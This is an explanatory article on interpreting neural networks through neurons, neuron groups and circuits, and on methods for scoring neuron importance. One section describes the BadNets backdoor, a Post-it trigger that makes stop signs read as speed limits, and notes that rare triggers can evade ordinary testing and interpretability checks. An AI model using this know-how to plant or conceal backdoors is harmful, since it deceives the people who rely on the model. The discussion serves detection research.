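# Interpreting neural networks through groups of neurons and their functional interactions

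## Neurons, neuron groups, circuits and backdoors

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Nobody can tell what the weights do just by reading them. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

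One family of these methods explains a network through groups of neurons. It identifies the neurons that matter for some behaviour, sorts them into groups and estimates how strongly each group affects the others. The result is a small diagram that represents a network of many thousands of neurons. Such diagrams are useful in security because someone with access to the training process can hide a behaviour in a network, and examining the neurons that produce the behaviour may reveal it when ordinary testing does not.

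### What a neuron is

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is high.

In a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, a neuron applies the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position in the image. Its activation is therefore a grid of numbers (a feature map), with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article on what image networks respond to, uses "neuron" for a single position in the grid and "channel" for the whole grid. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes that usage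 varies and treats the filter with its entire map as the neuron, which is also the usual sense in work on neuron groups. By this definition, a layer with 256 filters has 256 neurons, regardless of image size.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the token's vector. This running sum is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

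$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output at layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block, between its two weight matrices. Leaving out constant terms, the plain version of the block in Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

Column $j$ of $W_1$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ matches against the incoming vector $x$, and the neuron's activation $h_j$ is the strength of the match, with negative values set to zero. Row $j$ of $W_2$ is the neuron's output vector $w_j$. The block adds $h_1w_1 + h_2w_2 + \dots$ to the residual stream. The output vectors are fixed after training, so a neuron can only change how much of its vector it adds for each token. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) analysed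 this sum and found that the fixed vectors often encode concepts a person can recognise. In an example from *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), a neuron might match a direction that represents Ireland and add one that represents Dublin.

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other recent open models use a gated version of the block, which has three weight matrices instead of two. Each neuron now matches two patterns against the incoming vector, a gate pattern and a linear input pattern, and multiplies the results:

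$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If the gate match is 3 and the input match is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times its output vector from the residual stream. The same neuron may add the vector on another token. Shazeer found that models with gated blocks predicted text slightly better than models with plain ones, using the same amount of compute, but offered no explanation.

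Only some coordinates in a network count as neurons. If one rotated all the vectors in the residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave identically, but the stream's individual coordinates would mean something else. This does not work in the hidden layer of an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such coordinates a privileged basis and use "neuron" only for them. Convolutional channels also qualify. A privileged basis encourages concepts to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will.

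### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. *Feature Visualization* first described it, as unit 55 in layer mixed4e. Its method starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a neuron's activation, with an extra term that forces several resulting images to differ from one another. For most neurons the images share a theme, but for unit 55 they showed cats, foxes and cars.

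In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the neuron and reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The generated images contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so they rejected the explanation that cats and cars share some subtle visual property. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. Such neurons make a network hard to interpret because the ambiguity multiplies. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

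Olah and colleagues found a clue in the same network to why training would produce such a neuron. One layer contains a neuron dedicated to cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as a way to save neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still use the overall pattern to distinguish the two. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them in this way.

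Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a tiny model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the model needs a nonlinearity to filter that out. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. Interference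 can be smaller in high-dimensional spaces. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one proposed cause of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways polysemanticity can arise without superposition. The simplest is a rotation, in which two neurons store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whether superposition explains even the InceptionV1 case is disputed, since Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread that case.

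### Two reasons to study groups

A neuron group is a set of neurons that an analyst treats as one unit because they share a property, such as a concept, a pattern of firing or a role in a computation. In their paper on *NeurFlow*, a method for image classifiers, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for working with groups.

One neuron may respond to several concepts. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its activation alone doesn't show whether a picture contains a cat. Reading it together with a second neuron that responds to cars and dogs gives information that neither neuron gives alone. The most likely single cause is a car if both fire and a cat if only the first fires.

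Conversely, one concept may be spread over several neurons. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation, and only together do they cover all orientations. Facts in language models seem to work similarly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Someone who studies such neurons one at a time will tend to find that none of them matters much.

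Grouping neurons also has drawbacks. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so any method must first limit which groups it considers. A group can also be harder to interpret than its members. In the 2022 analysis of MLP output vectors, sums of vectors made less sense to people than the individual vectors did. The usefulness of grouping therefore depends a lot on which neurons are grouped together.

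### Circuits, and how to intervene on them

A circuit is a small set of components and the connections between them that together account for a behaviour. The idea took its present form in the Distill circuits articles of 2020, beginning with *Zoom In*. These articles analyse InceptionV1 by hand, neuron by neuron, and read the connections directly from the weights. In one circuit, early curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation and inhibit those of opposing orientation. In another, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other and then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

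Reading connections from weights is harder in a language model. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, where each contribution mixes with everything already there. Arora and colleagues therefore define a circuit's edges by causal influence, let the circuit differ from input to input, and count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

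Testing claims about influence requires intervening on something inside the network and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, which is simple but may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. Resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input, and patching does the same with an input chosen deliberately.

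The sentence pairs in Arora and colleagues' test data show why it helps to take the replacement activation from a closely matched input. A model should favour "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". To patch a neuron, one runs the model on "The parent", stores the neuron's activation, runs the model on "The parents" with the stored value in place, and checks whether the preference for "are" over "is" shrinks. Because the two inputs differ only in number, a shrinking preference suggests that the neuron carries information about number. If the replacement came from an unrelated sentence, the change could reflect many other differences between the inputs.

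Interventions also give two scores for a whole circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit itself is ablated, so lower is better, despite the name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

### Backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the classic demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) acted as a dishonest contractor hired to train a detector for American road signs. They copied stop-sign images from the training data, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the network on both the original and altered images. The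 detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it on it as a speed limit, with 95% confidence.

The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A customer who tests it on held-out photographs sees a normal score because none of them contains the yellow square. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, though a gain on warning signs offset much of that loss in the average. But the customer has no honestly trained network to compare it with, and a difference of that size could easily have an innocent cause.

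More testing of the same kind does not help much, because the tester would have to find the trigger by luck. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys triggers that include sunglasses, reflections, faint blended patterns and slight warps of the whole image. It describes two standard measures: clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen label. A customer can compute clean accuracy but would need to know the trigger to compute the attack success rate.

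In the last convolutional layer of one backdoored detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that appeared to fire only when the trigger was present. They based this on activations averaged over many images, so individual images could be exceptions. They also multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by a constant, then retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. Without the boost, the Swedish network scored 61.6% on images with the trigger and 74.9% on clean ones. When the weights were multiplied by 20, the scores fell to 45.1% and 68.3%. The boost strengthened the backdoor and had a smaller effect on clean images, so the neurons had a causal part in the backdoor. However, Gu and colleagues already knew the trigger when they looked for these neurons, and a defender usually does not.

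### Three shared steps

Methods that explain a network through neuron groups differ considerably in detail but follow a common outline. They first give each neuron an importance score, which estimates how much it contributes to the behaviour being studied. The direct way to get these scores is to ablate neurons one at a time, but this is slow. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and each would need its own run over the test inputs. Many methods therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes, and keep only the highest-scoring neurons.

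They then sort the remaining neurons into groups by the inputs that make them fire, by what they write, or by where they act in the computation. Finally, they give each connection between groups an edge weight, a number that estimates how strongly one group influences another. Errors in the early steps affect the later ones. A neuron mistakenly scored too low is left out of the groups, and if a group combines two unrelated functions, each of its edge weights mixes the effects of both.

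## How much a single neuron means on its own

If most neurons mix unrelated concepts, an analyst needs groups to recover meanings that no single neuron carries. But if most neurons already have one interpretable function, groups are mainly a convenient way to describe hundreds of neurons in a few lines. For years, most interpretability researchers leaned towards the first view. Three publications in October and November 2026 argued for something close to the second.

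### The older case against neurons

The cat-and-car neuron was the famous example, but Cammarata recalls two surveys from 2023 in which ordinary neurons were also hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which automated the writing of explanations, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

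Shone and Dunlap list further reasons why researchers gave up on neurons. A neuron's explanation could change with the dataset used to produce it. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, so knowing what a direction meant in one layer might not help in another. Facts also seemed to involve many neurons at once.

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect these findings. If a network combines unrelated features only because they rarely interfere, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so an analyst learns almost nothing from which features share a neuron. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The analyst studies those features instead of the neurons, but they only approximate the original network.

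### A new reading of InceptionV1

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdraws the paper's two best-known examples in his essay. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. 高 (2026) describes how the neuron responds in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat excite the neuron, and round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

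Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared visual property because the generated images contained whiskers and fur. Cammarata attributes these to the procedure that generated the images. The training photographs include so many cats and dogs that a search for the highest activation tends to add parts of them. His team kept the search closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for the inputs that suppress the neuron most. The suppressing inputs are the weaker evidence because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so a suppressed neuron outputs zero whether the picture shows a ball or a blank wall.

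The other example was the car signal that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. According to 高, the team traced gradients through this circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including cars seen from the front as well as dogs. On the older interpretation, later neurons would have to recover the car from the combined pattern, but Cammarata writes that nothing in the network uses that combination. It was also the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no others in the literature.

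He attributes the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. When he used newer architectural features without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large version had neurons for many specific kinds of car.

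In a harsher test, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so no signal could bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten separate detectors for different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

So a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. But this test somewhat favors Cammarata's view. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features overlapped, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph. Superposition, if it matters, seems more likely to show up in the obscure facts that a language model stores.

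### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, and he counts its positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

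Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. In practice this matters little to an analyst, who can see the sign of each activation.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so whether it seems to have one job depends on how weak an activation one counts. Because the auditing tool looked only at the preceding text, it sometimes reported unrelated jobs for this neuron when the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. He regards all these figures as rough guides, and says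 he included one partly because early reviewers felt lost without it.

Cammarata thinks most of what still looks polysemantic is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to related things, and from those to others. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but enough sensible steps can connect almost any two things, so the idea would explain very little if people applied it only after the fact. Cammarata has better evidence than that, since he retrained the original InceptionV1 and watched some of its least legible neurons expand to adjacent features.

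Even if he is right about how such neurons arise, a single activation is still ambiguous in practice. Recursive generalization gives a reason to expect that a neuron's meanings will be related, but someone who sees the "iy" neuron fire still has to find out which of its offshoots set it off, and other neurons are an obvious place to look.

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed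 the overall picture significantly. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing much about how thousands of them together produce an answer. Potts's complaint was fair when he made it, because the essay's figures for language models came from preliminary audits. A technical companion followed three weeks later.

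### Strong activations and modes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this "mixture of experts" model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert processes all tokens.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, in each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2%. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. Neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's case, because neurons look messiest when their activations are weak, and the model seems to depend least on those activations.

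However, loss is an average over a lot of text, so a behaviour that appears on only one token in a million, as a backdoor may well do, could disappear without noticeably changing the loss.

Measuring sparsity also doesn't reveal what a neuron means, so Tigges and colleagues then looked at what the strong activations do. They traced small subcircuits for each neuron in different contexts, recording which earlier neurons drive its activation and how later neurons use its output. They then clustered the subcircuits and called each cluster a "mode". Passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

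Counting modes makes sense if the aim is to understand the computation, but it makes the results harder to compare with those of older surveys. Researchers in those surveys mostly asked whether the inputs that excite a neuron resemble one another, which Tigges and colleagues treat as a secondary question. The improvement since 2023 therefore comes partly from better tools and partly from a different definition of success.

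Their other tests are closer to the old ones. AI agents experimented on neurons and described each one in plain language, and a second model had to use the descriptions.

- **Detection.** Given a description, the second model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The alternatives were random passages, which makes this fairly easy. A description that said only "ships" would separate Titanic passages from random text very well.
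- **Simulation.** The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron fires strongly. Putting the predicted values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to restore.
- **Writing new text.** The descriptions were good enough to produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

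The simulation result is the most informative of these, because a vague description would not predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. However, the result covers only strong activations.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry about both Goodfire texts. People want interpretability largely in order to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a lot depends on which texts the researchers used. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on jailbreaks and on "glitch tokens", which are strings that make models behave oddly. The objection carries particular weight for backdoors. If the collection contains no trigger, a description can fit a neuron perfectly on every text in it and still omit the one input that matters.

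### Larger models use more neurons per token

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

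| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the sparsity in Goodfire's own test depended on Tigges and colleagues leaving the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of the expert neurons alone. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

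Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. But they looked almost as selective when the study sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. The study did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, so the result may not hold there.

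These findings are consistent with the 90% estimate, since the study counted neurons without trying to label them. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning and a correct label, a large model would still be hard to read, because nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. A narrow behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, can involve far fewer neurons, but broader behaviours require a way of summarising them, and larger models need this more.

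### Reading what a neuron writes

Most researchers so far have judged a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. Shone and Dunlap judged it mainly by what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron has only one output vector, so it can fire on many kinds of text and still add the same thing each time. They read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

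The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. But in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the reverse of its output vector.

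In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This low rate counters the objection that a neuron's contribution is an unreadable mixture. But a neuron can serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. For example, someone who sees the John neuron fire still doesn't know whether the text concerns the Bible or computer security.

They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes much of the earlier concern about comparing neurons in different parts of a model. The neurons behind a single fact lie along several paths, and most of them are related to that fact. This is perhaps the best argument for grouping neurons even if each has a clear meaning, because no single neuron holds the fact.

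One recent result suggests caution about reading meanings straight from vectors. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt trained a single steering vector that pushed a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applied. He also trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks on their own and towards a third, unrelated task when added together.

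Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they show what a model can do with a direction but don't show what it usually does with a neuron's output. The second experiment is still a problem for labeling a group by combining its members' labels, because later layers receive the neurons' outputs already added together, and the sum may have a different effect than the separate labels suggest.

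## Scoring which neurons matter for a behaviour

To find the neurons that produce a particular behaviour, researchers turn the behaviour into a number and estimate how much each neuron contributes to it.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Just before its final step, a network computes a score called a logit for every possible answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For an image classifier, the number is often the logit of one class, such as "stop sign". For a language model, the usual choice is the difference between two logits. In the subject–verb test of Arora and colleagues, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are", it is

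$$m = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

A neuron that makes every verb equally more likely raises both logits equally and leaves their difference $m$ unchanged, so $m$ picks out the neurons that affect whether the verb is singular or plural.

Behaviour can also be measured by numbers other than the logit difference. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used a classifier's accuracy over many images. When a question has no obvious wrong answer whose logit could be subtracted, Arora and colleagues add up the five highest logits. The choice of measure matters because a neuron can strongly affect the logit of "are" without affecting the logit difference.

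### Ablating or patching one neuron

The direct way to score a neuron $v$ on an input $x$ is to replace its activation with some baseline value $v_0$ and see how far $m$ falls:

$$c(v) = m(x) - m(x;\ v \leftarrow v_0)$$

The baseline can be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a paired input such as "The parent". A positive score means the neuron supports the behaviour, and a negative score means the neuron suppresses it.

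Scoring every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B this way on 300 inputs would take about 138 million forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), and more if the analyst scores each token position separately.

Single-neuron scores can also mislead when neurons are redundant. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to make the model output "are". Removing only one has no effect, so each neuron scores 0, even though removing both would destroy the behaviour.

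Something like this may explain a surprising result from *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Mueller and colleagues scored connections between large components (attention heads and MLP blocks) by patching each one exactly, and compared the results with faster approximations. On one task in the small model Qwen2.5 0.5B, exact patching had an error of 0.49, where 0 is perfect and random scores give 0.72. Approximate scores for the same connections had errors between 0.01 and 0.18. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the effects of removing single parts may not predict the effect of removing many at once. They also ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which could account for some of the gap.

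### Activation times gradient

If $m$ depended on $v$ along a straight line, multiplying the gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ by the size of the change would give the exact effect of the replacement. This suggests the estimate

$$c(v) \approx (v(x) - v_0)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

With a baseline of zero, the formula is activation times gradient. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this as a first-order Taylor approximation to the effect of zeroing the neuron. When the baseline is the neuron's activation on a paired input, researchers call the method attribution patching.

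According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a neuron scores highly under attribution patching only if its activation differs between inputs such as "keys" and "key" and the output is sensitive to that difference. A neuron with an activation of 4 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and a gradient of 0.5, scores (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. If later layers didn't use the neuron's activation, its gradient and score would be 0, however well it detected plurals.

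One backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input, computes the gradients for all neurons at once. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate because it assumes that the output changes in a straight line as an activation changes. The gradient it uses describes the effect of a very small change, and patching often makes a large one. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real patching on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. These scores were for whole blocks, and the estimates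 may be better for single neurons.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises steadily to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays there. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ therefore raises the output by 1, and $x$ is the only possible cause. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and the formula above gives $x$ a score of 0.

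Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the actual value. For a neuron it reads

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = (v(x) - v_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v_0 + \alpha (v(x) - v_0)} d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance travelled is 2, so their product is 1, which is the full rise in the output.

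A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With ten steps, at $x = 0.2, 0.4, \dots, 2$, only the first four points lie on the slope (counting the gradient at the corner as 0), so the estimate is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. A hundred steps give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, while Arora and colleagues used 10 for language models.

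When the method scores a network's inputs, the scores add up exactly to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. The property does not automatically hold for neurons inside the network. Researchers use several versions of the method to score these neurons. One version moves the input from its baseline to its actual value and records each neuron's gradient along the way. Another, which Arora and colleagues used for their main comparison, moves the neurons' activations instead. According to Mueller and colleagues, the compute this second version needs scales with the number of steps times the number of layers. Arora and colleagues consider an older version, called conductance, more principled than either because it tracks how much the neuron actually changes at each step, but recent benchmarks leave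 it out. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) traces the search for "knowledge neurons", which help a model recall facts, back to conductance.

Integrated gradients can also divide credit in a questionable way. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Along the straight path between these points, the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets all the credit. Yet the output would have stayed at 0 if the second input had not risen.

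### RelP

Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) uses a single backward pass, but it computes the gradient using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is an older method for tracing a network's output back to its input.

The idea is to run the network normally and then treat its awkward nonlinear parts as constants. In a Llama model, these are the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream before each block, and the $1/(1+e^{-z})$ part of Swish. Each keeps the value it had on this particular input. What remains is almost linear, so its gradients are less erratic:

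$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = (v(x) - v_0)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

The "almost" comes from the gated MLP block, where each neuron still multiplies two matches with the incoming vector. For example, a neuron with a gate match of 3 and an input match of −2 has an activation of about −5.7. Tracing the activation back through the gate match assigns −5.7 to the incoming vector, and tracing it through the input match assigns another −5.7, so the total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication, which stops credit from doubling at every MLP block.

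In the GPT-2 Large test where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained 0.956 with RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. RelP also takes more work to apply to a new architecture, because the user has to choose suitable rules for each kind of layer.

RelP does not fix the flat-gradient example. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is off, and freezing it in that state gives a gradient of 0 again. Sundararajan and colleagues made the more general objection that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This also applies to RelP, since its scores depend on which parts of a calculation we choose to freeze.

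### Neuron Shapley

All the methods so far start from the intact network, which is why two neurons that back each other up can both score 0. Ghorbani and Zou avoid this by measuring what a neuron adds to every possible subset of the other neurons. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. If $N$ is the set of all neurons and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ work normally, neuron $i$ scores

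$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the subsets of each size, so dividing by it gives every size equal weight. Suppose either of two neurons is sufficient for the behaviour. Each adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when the other is present, so each scores 0.5, and together they account for the whole behaviour.

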